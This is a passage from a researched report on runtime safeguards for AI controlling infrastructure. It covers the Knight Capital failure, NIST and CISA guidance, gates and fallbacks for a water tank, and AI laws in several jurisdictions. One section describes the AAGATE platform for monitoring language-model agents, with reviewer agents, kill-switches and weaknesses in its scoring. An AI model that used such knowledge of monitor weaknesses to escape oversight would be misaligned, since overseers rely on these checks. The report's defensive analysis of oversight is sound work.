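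According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that also triggered the old function. It was supposed to stop once a customer's order was complete, but an earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades.

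The router received 212 customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff had the authority to intervene but didn't know what to turn off. They tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

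The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to an exchange to gate orders with automatic checks before an order reaches the market. The checks must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as apparent errors, such as duplicate orders or orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, so customers cannot switch them off.

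The SEC found several gaps in Knight's controls:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it.
- The main tool for monitoring the firm's exposure relied on people watching a screen and sent no automatic alerts.
- Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check new code on the servers, and inadequate guidance on how to respond to a major malfunction.

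Enforcing the existing limit would probably have been enough. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At a steady rate, these positions would have grown by $2.5 million a second and reached the account's limit in less than one second. If a person had noticed the problem in one minute, which would be very fast, the positions would already have reached about $148 million.

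Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The case is relevant to AI because the missing checks would have worked without any knowledge of the program behind the orders, though it doesn't show how often AI fails.

### What separates the successes from the failure

| Case | What the automation could change | Checks outside it | Fallback | Reported result |
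|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling settings in a narrow range | Local control system | Conventional rules | About 30% better cooling efficiency than in the past |
| Two buildings | 12 settings, within 59 limits | Building management system | Conventional controller | 9% and 13% less energy than that controller |
| Yokkaichi column | Two valves | Interlocks and emergency shutdown | Manual valve control | 40% less steam than manual control |
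| Knight Capital | Share orders, with no enforced limit on the total | None that stopped the orders | None ready | Loss of more than $460 million |

All three AI systems had a small range of actions, a fallback that staff already knew, and checks outside the AI, so we can't tell from these cases how much each feature contributed. Knight's failure offers some evidence, because a person who had practiced using an off switch could have reduced the loss, but only an automatic check could have prevented most of it.

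Cooling plants and distillation columns also change over minutes, which leaves time for a second check and often for a person to intervene. The good results are therefore weak evidence about equipment that has to respond within milliseconds. Even a familiar fallback can be unsuitable, as Waymo found when its cars stopped in the middle of the street.

It is harder to judge how independent the outside checks were. Gamble and Gao describe two layers of limits but don't say whether both relied on the same sensors. The separate shutdown system at Yokkaichi is probably the strongest arrangement, since chemical plants had such systems long before anyone connected an AI to a plant.

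### The cases nobody publishes

Companies have more reason to publish a 40% saving than to report that they switched off a controller after a month. Suppose 20 plants try an AI controller, and 8 keep it while 12 abandon it. If 6 of the successful plants and 1 of the others publish their results, the published success rate will be 86%, though the true rate is 40%.

Failures usually become public through outsiders. A regulator with the power to demand documents provided the details about Knight, and a newspaper made the interruption at Amazon Web Services widely known. PJM's list of its abandoned projects is an exception, but PJM isn't trying to sell AI and so has less commercial reason to hide failures.

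Even if accurate, Yokkaichi's record of four years without a model-related problem is too short to show that such problems are rare. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that they occur less than 0.75 times a year, or once every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower. Ten similar columns with the same record would lower that limit to about one problem per column every 13 years, but only if their owners also reported any years with problems.

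The most useful missing figures are probably also the easiest to collect. A gate can automatically count the actions it passed, changed and refused, and the times the fallback took over. A vendor that has run such a system for years should have these counts, and a utility can ask for them before buying. The utility would also need to see the limits, because a very low number of refusals may mean either that the AI is good or that the limits are too loose.

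## How do voluntary risk frameworks become operating controls?

The companies in these cases chose their own limits, and Knight Capital chose one that nothing enforced. Several official documents now give guidance on such choices. The broadest is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It is voluntary, though some laws refer to it. It contains no water levels, response times or failure rates, so a utility has to do a lot of work to turn it into controls on a pump.

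### The four functions

NIST divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk. Map covers what the system is for, where it will run and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers acting on the results. At the water tank, the utility would decide who may switch off the AI (Govern), record that the AI could overfill the tank or run it dry (Map), count how often the gate intervenes (Measure) and take the AI out of service if the count gets too high (Manage).

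NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 72 items. Users can pick the ones they need, and NIST stresses that the items are not a checklist. Six of them matter most once a system is running:

| Item | What should be in place | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Documented limits on the risk the organisation will accept | At most one overflow in 500 years |
| Map 3.5 | Processes for human oversight, which the organisation has defined, assessed and documented | An operator supervises the AI, and test proposals show how many bad ones the operator catches |
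| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the AI and its components "when in production" | A monitor compares the level with the flow through the pump |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, and a demonstration that the remaining risk is within the tolerance and the AI "can fail safely" | The utility regularly tests the gate and the float switch |
| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and clear responsibilities "to supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI that does not perform as intended | An off switch, and a named person on every shift who may use it |
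| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan that includes override, incident response, recovery and change management | Engineers recalculate the gate's limit when a crew fits a new pump |

Measure 2.6 is the most demanding of the six. It covers failing safely when the AI operates "beyond its knowledge limits", and its metrics include the response time to a failure. But it refers to the risk tolerance that the organisation chose under Map 1.5. If a utility documented one overflow a year as acceptable, which is the rate assumed earlier for a tank with no protection, it could stay within its tolerance without any gate.

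NIST does give one general limit. When the risk is unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" (quoted in Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). At the tank, this means giving control to the float switch before disconnecting the AI.

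The Playbook, NIST's voluntary companion to the framework, gives more detailed advice. One of its suggestions for Manage 2.4, as listed in *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC, is to apply "protocols, resources, and metrics" to decisions to bypass or deactivate an AI. To follow this, the utility needs a metric for switching off the AI, but it still has to choose the metric and the value.

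### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

A profile adapts the framework to one group of users, so its priorities depend on who those users are. Barrett and colleagues wrote theirs for developers of large general-purpose models. Its priority steps include only two of the six items in the table, Map 1.5 and Manage 2.4. That is reasonable for a company that builds models and runs no plant, but a water utility also needs the other four.

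NIST is working on a profile for critical infrastructure operators. In a short concept note dated 7 April, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile will guide operators towards specific practices and help them explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. They list four properties that critical infrastructure needs: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. The note does not define these properties, and three are harder to apply than they sound.

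Deterministic behaviour means that the same inputs always produce the same output. A float switch is deterministic, but a language model usually isn't, because engineers build in some randomness. The requirement would rule out many language models if it applies to the AI itself, but if it applies only to the safety function, the tank's gate already meets it, whatever the AI does. A deterministic AI can still be wrong, and can make the same mistake every time.

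Graceful degradation means losing performance in stages instead of all at once. If the tank's demand forecast failed, the utility could first restrict the AI to levels between 2.5 m and 4.5 m, then hand over to the float switch if the problem continued. Fail-safe operation means a failure leaves the plant in a safe state. The tank has no single safe state, because stopping the pump eventually empties it, so the utility has to choose a response for each kind of failure.

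Some of the note's examples match designs that engineers have already tested. Robots and vehicles with "deterministic fail-safe controllers" resemble the Simplex architecture, and an optimiser that alerts its supervisors as it degrades resembles a monitored fallback. But Sheh and Stanley set no thresholds or test methods. They ask the industry to report current uses of AI, contradictions in existing guidance, and policies that must be reinterpreted to make sense for AI. According to NIST's *Concept Note* page, people can contribute through a mailing list and a planned Slack channel.

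As of early December 2026, NIST had apparently published neither a draft of the profile nor a revised AI RMF, though its website says it is updating version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of the six items mentions these subjects, so that instruction alone would not affect them. The revision could go further, so a utility should record which version it used.

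NIST's other recent drafts, including its Cyber AI Profile and a set of security controls for AI systems, deal mainly with security. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed on 30 November, adds material on water systems and network monitoring, but NIST's summary of the changes doesn't mention AI. The guide also discusses the NIST Risk Management Framework, an older cybersecurity framework that is easy to confuse with the AI RMF.

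### Why NIST now writes "super intelligence"

Searches for these documents should include both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", or SI. President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the first term with the second on 29 September 2026, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. NIST updated its AI programme page the next day, though one heading still uses "AI".

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order, which defines "super intelligence" by the existing legal definition of AI. CISA uses the same definition, so even a simple model that sets the tank's pump speed counts as "super intelligence". NIST's documents therefore still cover more than machines that surpass people, which is what "superintelligence" usually means. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, writes that the order leaves existing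 legal definitions unchanged for now. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", so a Californian utility may receive state and federal documents that use different names for the same pump controller.

### The operating advice in the joint guidance

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is also voluntary but more operational. The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs become too inaccurate or unsafe. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

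The tank needs two thresholds of this kind. One applies to a single decision, so that at a reading of 4.75 m the gate blocks the AI and the float switch takes over. The other applies to the AI's performance over time, because a gate that keeps intervening may be protecting the tank from an AI that no longer works.

Suppose the gate intervenes twice a day on average when the AI is working normally, and the utility suspends the AI after eight interventions in one day. If interventions are independent, an AI that is working normally would reach eight on about 1 day in 900. That is one unnecessary suspension every two and a half years at a single tank, or one every 23 days across all 40. If the AI deteriorated until the gate intervened six times a day on average, it would reach eight on about 1 day in 4. A storm can cause many interventions in a few hours, so unnecessary suspensions would be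 more frequent than this estimate. The utility could raise the limit, but it would then take longer to notice that the AI had deteriorated.

The agencies also recommend points at which a person has to step in. Where an AI actively changes the control logic, these could depend on a safety threshold, an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. At the tank, the AI might need an operator's approval to continue when:

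- the level leaves the range from 2.5 m to 4.5 m
- a pressure gauge and the level sensor differ by more than 0.10 m
- a crew has changed the pump, or the vendor has changed the model

The log should record the time and the AI's inputs and outputs. The tank's AI, like a language-model agent, needs its own identity in the log, separate from those of people and other machines.

Adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways to fail, according to CISA. The agencies advise operators to cover these failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Suppose the tank's old overflow procedure begins with an operator reducing the pump speed. An AI that sends a new speed every five minutes could undo that change before the operator reaches the second step, so the procedure now has to begin by disconnecting the AI.

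The agencies also suggest that supplier contracts require vendors to disclose how their products use AI and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The contracts should let the operator control when AI features are on or off. Otherwise, a utility that acquires AI through an ordinary software upgrade may be unable to turn it off without losing the rest of the product.

The agencies advise that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector could find faults that a setpoint misses, but it would also raise false alarms and miss other faults. The tank's utility should therefore keep the 4.75 m limit and add anomaly detection alongside it.

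CISA's fictional example shows how much is left to the operator. A company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. It also caps network bandwidth use at 80%. However, it requires only that false alarms be "rare". False alarms can easily overload a control room, so this requirement needed a number at least as much as the others did.

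### Who is responsible for what

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which is also voluntary, divides the work among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Under the framework, providers should secure their computing facilities and watch for suspicious activity. Developers should test models for failures and vulnerabilities. Operators should deploy AI securely, monitor its performance and be open with the public about how they use it.

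For the tank, the cloud company would protect the server, the vendor would test the model, and the utility would monitor the pump and report faults to the vendor. This division is sensible but leaves open who sets the 4.75 m limit. The vendor doesn't know how fast the tank fills or how accurate its level sensor is, while the utility may not know how the model behaves with unfamiliar data. The utility should set the limit because it operates the tank and the calculation doesn't depend on the model.

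CISA wants the organisation's senior leaders, AI and plant experts, and cybersecurity team to share in governance, with vendors involved where necessary. The agencies state that people remain responsible for functional safety. The guidance does not specify who may restart the AI overnight, so the utility must name that person in its roster.

How companies should divide responsibility for AI incidents is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November after a May workshop, lists coordination between developers, deployers and users as an area for future work, along with monitoring and evidence collection. If a vendor's overnight update causes the tank's AI to choose worse pump speeds, the utility may have the pump's log and the vendor the model's. They should agree before the update on how to combine the logs.

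### From a framework item to a working limit

The utility can turn an item into a control in a series of steps, starting with naming a hazard and choosing something to measure, and ending with a test. The table shows these steps for three of the tank's hazards. The values are examples, except for the limits calculated earlier, and the last column gives the source of each step.

| Step | Overfilling | Stuck level sensor | Declining AI | Who supplies it |
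|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework item | Measure 2.6 | Measure 2.4 | Manage 2.4 | NIST |
| Hazard | The AI fills the tank past 5.0 m | The reading stays the same while the tank fills | The AI no longer suits the town's demand | CISA lists general risks; the utility finds its own |
| Measured quantity | Level reading at each five-minute check | Gap between the expected and measured rise over five cycles | Gate interventions per day | Utility |
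| Threshold | 4.75 m | More than 0.20 m | 8 | Utility |
| Automatic response | The float switch takes over until the reading falls to 4.40 m | The float switch takes over until someone repairs the sensor | The float switch takes over until an engineer approves the AI's return | CISA recommends a fallback; the utility designs it |
| Responsible person | Control engineer | Instrument technician | Operations manager | NIST and CISA call for clear roles; the utility assigns them |
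| Log | Reading, proposed speed and final command | Expected and measured rise, time and repair | Daily count, model version and reason for return | CISA gives the basic contents; the utility adds the rest |
| Test | Simulated high reading every month | Frozen sensor signal every three months | Replay of bad proposals after each model update | NIST calls for regular evaluation; the utility designs the test |

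The utility has to come up with the measured quantities and thresholds itself, and these determine whether the controls work. The frameworks are most useful for the other steps, such as deciding who reads the log, which an engineer might forget while concentrating on calculating the 4.75 m limit.

A complete table can also contain a control that doesn't work. Suppose the sensor sticks at 4.70 m while the pump runs at full speed and the level rises by 0.10 m per cycle. The reading stays below 4.75 m, so the gate lets the AI continue. The gap between the expected and measured rise reaches 0.20 m after two cycles but doesn't exceed 0.20 m until the third, when the true level is already 5.00 m. The inflow takes another cycle to stop, so the tank overflows.

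An auditor who checked only that every cell was filled in would find nothing wrong with this control. The quarterly test would reveal the problem only if the engineers froze the signal near the top of the tank. The utility could lower its threshold, but normal sensor error alone can produce a gap of 0.10 m between two readings, and flow meter error could add to it. The separate float switch at 4.80 m, described earlier, is a better solution.

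The number of tests also has to match the risk tolerance. To meet the target of one overflow in 500 years, the gate may fail at most 1 in 50 times that it has to act. By the rule of three, the utility needs 150 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. At one test a month, this would take 12 and a half years at a single tank. If all 40 sites have the same gate, four monthly rounds would provide 160 tests. These would detect random faults such as worn relays, but a design error shared by all the gates could pass every round.

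Map 3.5 and Manage 4.1 are harder to put in the table because they cover people and changes. For Map 3.5, the utility can measure how many known bad proposals its operators catch, and set a minimum below which it stops relying on their approval. For Manage 4.1, it can add a line to the pump replacement form requiring an engineer to recalculate the switch point before anyone reconnects the AI. With the larger pump in the earlier example, the recalculation would lower the switch point from 4.75 m to 4.65 m and prevent an overflow.

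### AAGATE: a framework turned into software

Some developers have tried to turn the AI RMF into a product. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, argue that the framework's flexibility can be a barrier for organisations that want a clear starting point. They present an open-source platform for controlling language-model agents, with components for all four functions:

- **Govern:** The platform runs only software with a verified digital signature, and checks the identity of every component.
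- **Map:** A registry lists the agents and their abilities, and a single gateway handles everything they do outside the system.
- **Measure:** Monitors score unusual behaviour and possible breaches of policy.
- **Manage:** A second agent, using a different model, reviews the first agent's plans. If it raises a critical alert, the platform cuts off the first agent's outgoing connections.

The gateway works much like the power grid gateway described earlier, with a rate limit on requests and a broader set of monitors around it.

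Huang and colleagues built a prototype and show screenshots of it, but they don't report test results, such as how many harmful actions the platform stops, how many good ones it blocks or how long its "millisecond kill-switch" takes to work. The assistant for the Greek grid has far fewer controls but stronger evidence for them, because its developers ran it with and without them.

The scoring also has a weakness, because a low score on one scale can offset a very high score on another, as in the weighted sums that Zabolotnii criticised. In one example, a problem in the software supply chain scores 9.3 on a standard severity scale but only 1.0 for risks specific to agents. The combined score is 5.0, and the platform tracks the problem, patches it and notifies the owner. A patch may be the right response here, but the combined score doesn't show that the problem was rated very severe on one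 scale.

Huang and colleagues include detailed tables of who does what, which many technical papers leave out. However, the tables make the platform's own governing agent "accountable" for defining the second agent's alerts and for isolating a suspect agent. A program can carry out these tasks, but nobody can question or discipline it after an accident. A utility that copied the tables would need to name a person in that role instead.

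The platform would also need major changes before it could protect physical equipment. Cutting an agent's connections stops new commands, but a pump would keep running at the last speed it received unless a fallback took over. The platform uses a language model to turn written policies into rules that software can enforce. A faithful translation of a policy that the tank level must stay below 5.0 m would set the limit at 5.0 m. But the correct switch point of 4.75 m depends on the pump, the sensor and the delay, which aren't in the policy.

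### Does a voluntary framework produce more than paperwork?

Critics of voluntary frameworks can point out that 37 of the AI RMF's 72 items call for documentation. An organisation can do much of this without changing any equipment. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have been a valid entry under Map 1.5, but it didn't stop any orders.

This criticism applies less to the items on operation. Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring, Measure 2.6 for a demonstration of safety, and Manage 2.4 for mechanisms that are "in place and applied". A utility with only a written policy has achieved none of these. But no one has to check, and an organisation may leave out the hardest items.

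Certification is only part of the solution to turning a voluntary framework into operating controls. NIST has published a table that matches items in its framework to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which helps companies avoid doing the same work twice. But a certificate for a company's management system does not prove that a particular gate will stop a particular pump in time.

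The case for flexibility is that the right control varies too much for a single rule. NIST intends the AI RMF for organisations of every size and in every sector. A national limit of 4.75 m would not suit every water tank. A small utility can't work through the framework's 72 items for every model it uses, and may get more protection from one well-tested float switch.

These are good reasons to let operators choose their own numbers, but not to let them operate without any. The planned profile could have every operator of an AI that takes actions provide a switch-off threshold, the calculation behind it and the date of the last successful test, without prescribing the threshold itself. Thresholds could still differ between a water tank and a power grid, and an empty policy would be much easier to recognise.

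Voluntary guidance can also gain force without a new law. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the draft Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. The same could happen with the profile for critical infrastructure. Utilities would then have a stronger reason to follow it, but also a reason to produce documents that look good in court.

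No published study seems to compare accident rates between organisations that follow the AI RMF and those that don't. Until one does, a regulator or customer can learn more from a demonstration than from a completed form. For Manage 2.4, they could ask the utility to switch off the tank's AI during an ordinary shift, then time how long the float switch takes to take over and check whether the log shows who gave the order.

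## Which laws require runtime controls?

As of December 2026, only a few laws require any runtime controls on AI in critical infrastructure, and the most detailed one doesn't apply yet. Some older rules that don't mention AI are stricter.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What must exist while the AI runs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Logs, human oversight and a safe way to stop the AI | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
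| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or use it to provide services | Human supervision, with an emergency stop | In force, with most fines deferred |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Anyone who lets a critical AI system control an infrastructure facility | Only a written risk policy | In force |
| California's SB 833 | State agencies | Live monitoring, and approval of each action or periodic review | Failed |
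| New York's order | Electric, gas and water utilities | Nothing, but utilities must report their AI uses and policies | In force |
| US grid reliability standards | Owners and operators of the main power grid | Certified people in charge in real time | In force |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property (Council of the European Union, 2024). An introductory note narrows this to parts that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to work, such as a system that monitors water pressure.

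The water tank shows how hard this definition is to apply. An AI that raised the alarm at a high water level would clearly be a safety component. The AI that sets the pump speed doesn't protect the tank, but its failure could flood a street. The utility might argue that a failure endangers nobody because the float switch would take over. If regulators accepted this argument, utilities would have a legal reason to install a gate, but they would have to prove that it works. The law firm Cooley lists scope clarifications among the 2026 amendments, so utilities should check the amended text before they classify a system.

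The supplier of a high-risk system must meet most of the requirements, and the utility that uses it has separate duties.

| Article | Duty | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The supplier identifies and reduces risks throughout the system's life, until the remaining risk is acceptable | The supplier tests what the AI does when the level sensor sticks |
| 12: logging | The system records events automatically | The log holds the level reading and the proposed speed |
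| 14: human oversight | People can understand the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | The control room has an off switch that hands the pump to the float switch |
| 15: robustness | The system withstands errors, faults and attacks | The AI rejects an impossible level reading |
| 26: duties of users | The utility assigns trained people with the authority to oversee the AI, monitors it, suspends it if it becomes dangerous and keeps the logs for at least six months | A named operator on each shift may switch off the AI |

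Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the stop procedure to halt the system in a safe state, so a tank controlled by AI would need a fallback as well as an off switch. But the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. It requires confirmation by two people only when AI identifies someone from biometric data. Having one operator supervise 40 tanks, with the ability to interrupt the AI, could therefore satisfy Article 14.

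The Act does not strictly require an automatic gate either. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust, and leaves the choice to the supplier. An override alone can be too slow for fast systems, as it would have been for Knight Capital. For these systems, the requirement for a gate would have to come from risk management under Article 9, if the supplier concludes that the remaining risk is unacceptable without one.

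Suppliers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, with no outside inspection before sale. National authorities can later fine a supplier or user up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The supplier must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it. The 2026 amendments gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

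### Why the European dates moved

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, on 27 July, an amending regulation came into force that postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Summaries usually mention recruitment and education, but critical infrastructure is in the same annex.
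- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

The law firm COBALT says a practical reason for the delay is that the technical standards, the system for assessing compliance and the Commission's guidelines are still unfinished. A supplier that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. Without these standards, each supplier has to decide for itself how robust a pump controller, for example, should be.

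Systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a pump AI in mid-2027 might run it for years without meeting the requirements. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change. If they do, a utility may put off retraining a model that has drifted, which would make the system less safe.

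### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) explains that the Act places most of its duties on "high-impact" AI, whereas the EU sorts systems into four levels of risk. According to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, high-impact AI can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area such as energy supply, drinking water production, nuclear facilities or transport. An AI that doses chlorine at a treatment works is clearly in a listed area, but one that controls a pump moving treated water into a tank may not be, because the pump is part of distribution.

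The law splits runtime duties between AI developers and the businesses that use their systems to provide services, according to Eichen's article for the privacy association IAPP. The developer must build in error detection and an emergency stop, and define when a person should intervene. The service provider must apply those criteria and keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system. It may adopt the developer's measures for some duties, such as risk management, but it remains responsible for its own human supervision.

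Government guidelines also generally exclude a system from the high-impact category if a person with proper authority really examines its output and makes the final decision. A system is more likely to count as high-impact if the review is mostly a formality. Eichen notes that the guidelines are not binding and that review does not matter in every sector. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the guidelines also include criteria for energy and drinking water, and a procedure for asking the government to confirm a system's status.

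The distinction is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to exaggerate how carefully their staff check the AI. A regulator could verify companies' claims using the review times and test proposals described earlier.

The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tenth of the cost assumed earlier for one harmful pump decision. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the government is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. The government can still order a company to correct a problem, according to Eichen, and this may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

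It is less clear whether the law binds a utility that buys an AI and uses it only on its own pumps. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry's rules changed whom the law protects. The original structure protected everyone an AI affects from both its developers and the organisations that use it. The rules instead protect "users" from suppliers, and users can include those organisations. On this reading, the law could protect a water utility, even though the utility controls the pump and its customers would suffer from a mistake. Park considers this a structural flaw, and a presidential council has called for amendments.

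### Montana's missing off switch

Montana nearly required a fallback by law. The bill first introduced in the Montana Legislature in 2025 covered any critical infrastructure facility that an AI system controls, wholly or partly. The organisation using the AI would have had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time"
- consider what a full shutdown might disrupt
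- adopt a risk policy with a fallback, then test it and review it every year

Legislators removed all three duties. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as softening a shutdown duty into a paperwork duty. The version that passed, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), only requires the organisation to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying" the AI. In developing the policy, the organisation has to consider the latest version of NIST's framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework. A plan written to meet federal requirements is enough.

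The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for not having one. Considering a framework is a much weaker duty than following it. A utility could legally connect an AI to a pump today, write the policy next year and never install an off switch, as long as the policy counted as reasonable.

The duty's scope is also uncertain because it applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task", and a utility might argue that setting a pump speed is one. It cites ISO/IEC standard 4200, presumably meaning 42001, and the apparent error remains in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

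The Act's main purpose is to limit regulation. It requires any state or local restriction on private computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as such an interest, but the final Act instead lists the existence of a risk policy. Because the list is open-ended, Montana could still pass a shutdown rule, but it would be harder to defend in court than under the original bill.

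### California's approval bill

California's SB 833 had the strictest human oversight requirement of these measures. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described it as "putting a human in the loop" in his office's press release, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The final version, dated 17 July 2025, would have applied to state agencies that operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A person would have had to monitor each AI system in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out.

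The bill had a large exception. If an agency's own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive", the agency would have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead. The bill set no interval for these reviews and no penalty for a wrong finding. An earlier version exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise.

The bill also would not have covered most of the state's infrastructure, since cities and private companies run most water and power systems. *SB 833* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, cites the state's grid operator as an example of AI use in energy. But that operator is a nonprofit corporation, so the bill probably would not have covered it.

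Legislators had already removed a section that might have been more useful than the approval rule. It would have required reports of AI failures in critical infrastructure, including any that needed "manual intervention to prevent harm or restore service". The most urgent reports would have been due within four hours. Each report would have covered how well human oversight worked, evidence that companies rarely publish. Industry groups led by TechNet objected that the state might not keep confidential data safe and could publish details before anyone had established the facts. McNerney agreed to drop the section because of such concerns and possible conflicts with other bills.

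The Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0, and the privacy committee approved it by 15 to 0. It then stalled in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which held it on 13 August 2026, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 833*. The session has since ended, so the bill is dead. The record gives no reason for the committee's decision, but that committee's job is to examine costs, and its staff had estimated them as high:

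- The Department of Technology expected to spend $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that.
- The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year after that, for six positions and monitoring software.
- All the affected agencies together might have spent tens of millions of dollars a year.

The state's fire department already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not estimate what this cost.

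### Is mandatory approval too slow and too expensive?

For frequent decisions, the objection is correct. At 4 minutes per review, checking all 11,520 daily decisions at the utility's 40 tanks would take 768 hours of work a day, which would require 32 operators on duty at all times. With a gate in place, the reviews would also cost far more than they saved.

Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that supported SB 833, replied that an accident in critical infrastructure would cost far more than the bill, calling the cost "incalculable". An accident could easily cost more than the oversight, but this does not show that requiring approval would prevent one. If operators approved decisions without checking them, the state would pay for the reviews and could still have the accident.

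Supporters have a better reply in the bill's exception, which recognised that some systems can't wait for approval. But the exception replaced approval with periodic review, which finds a bad decision only after the pump has acted on it. The bill could have required agencies that skipped approval to have a tested gate that limits what the AI can do between reviews.

A law could also require people to approve the AI's limits rather than its individual actions. If an operator approved one daily plan per tank, with a permitted range of levels and speeds, the 40 approvals would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Operators would still individually approve rare, irreversible actions, such as releasing a batch of treated water.

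### New York's audit and the question of federal override

New York has started by finding out what AI its utilities use. In September 2026, the Public Service Commission ordered inventories and policies, due by 16 November. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities will have to report twice a year.

The order does not require any runtime control, but Utility Dive reports that the commission will assess the utilities' procedures against commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. This could give a voluntary framework like NIST's real influence, because the same commission regulates the utilities' rates and service. The commission is also concerned about "functional brittleness", where a system works well until conditions change. A written policy would not reveal this problem.

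An inventory is a useful first step because organisations don't always recognise their own AI. The committee's analysis of SB 833 cites a Californian survey in which none of the 198 state bodies that responded reported using a high-risk automated decision system. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in state agencies. The survey's definition of high-risk covered decisions about people, such as access to housing or credit, so a pump controller might not have counted.

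Congress could still override state measures. Park recounts that the Trump administration sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the Senate removed the clause that would have imposed it. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for national AI legislation with six priorities, including protecting children and enabling innovation. None of the six specifically addresses controlling AI in infrastructure. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override by early December 2026.

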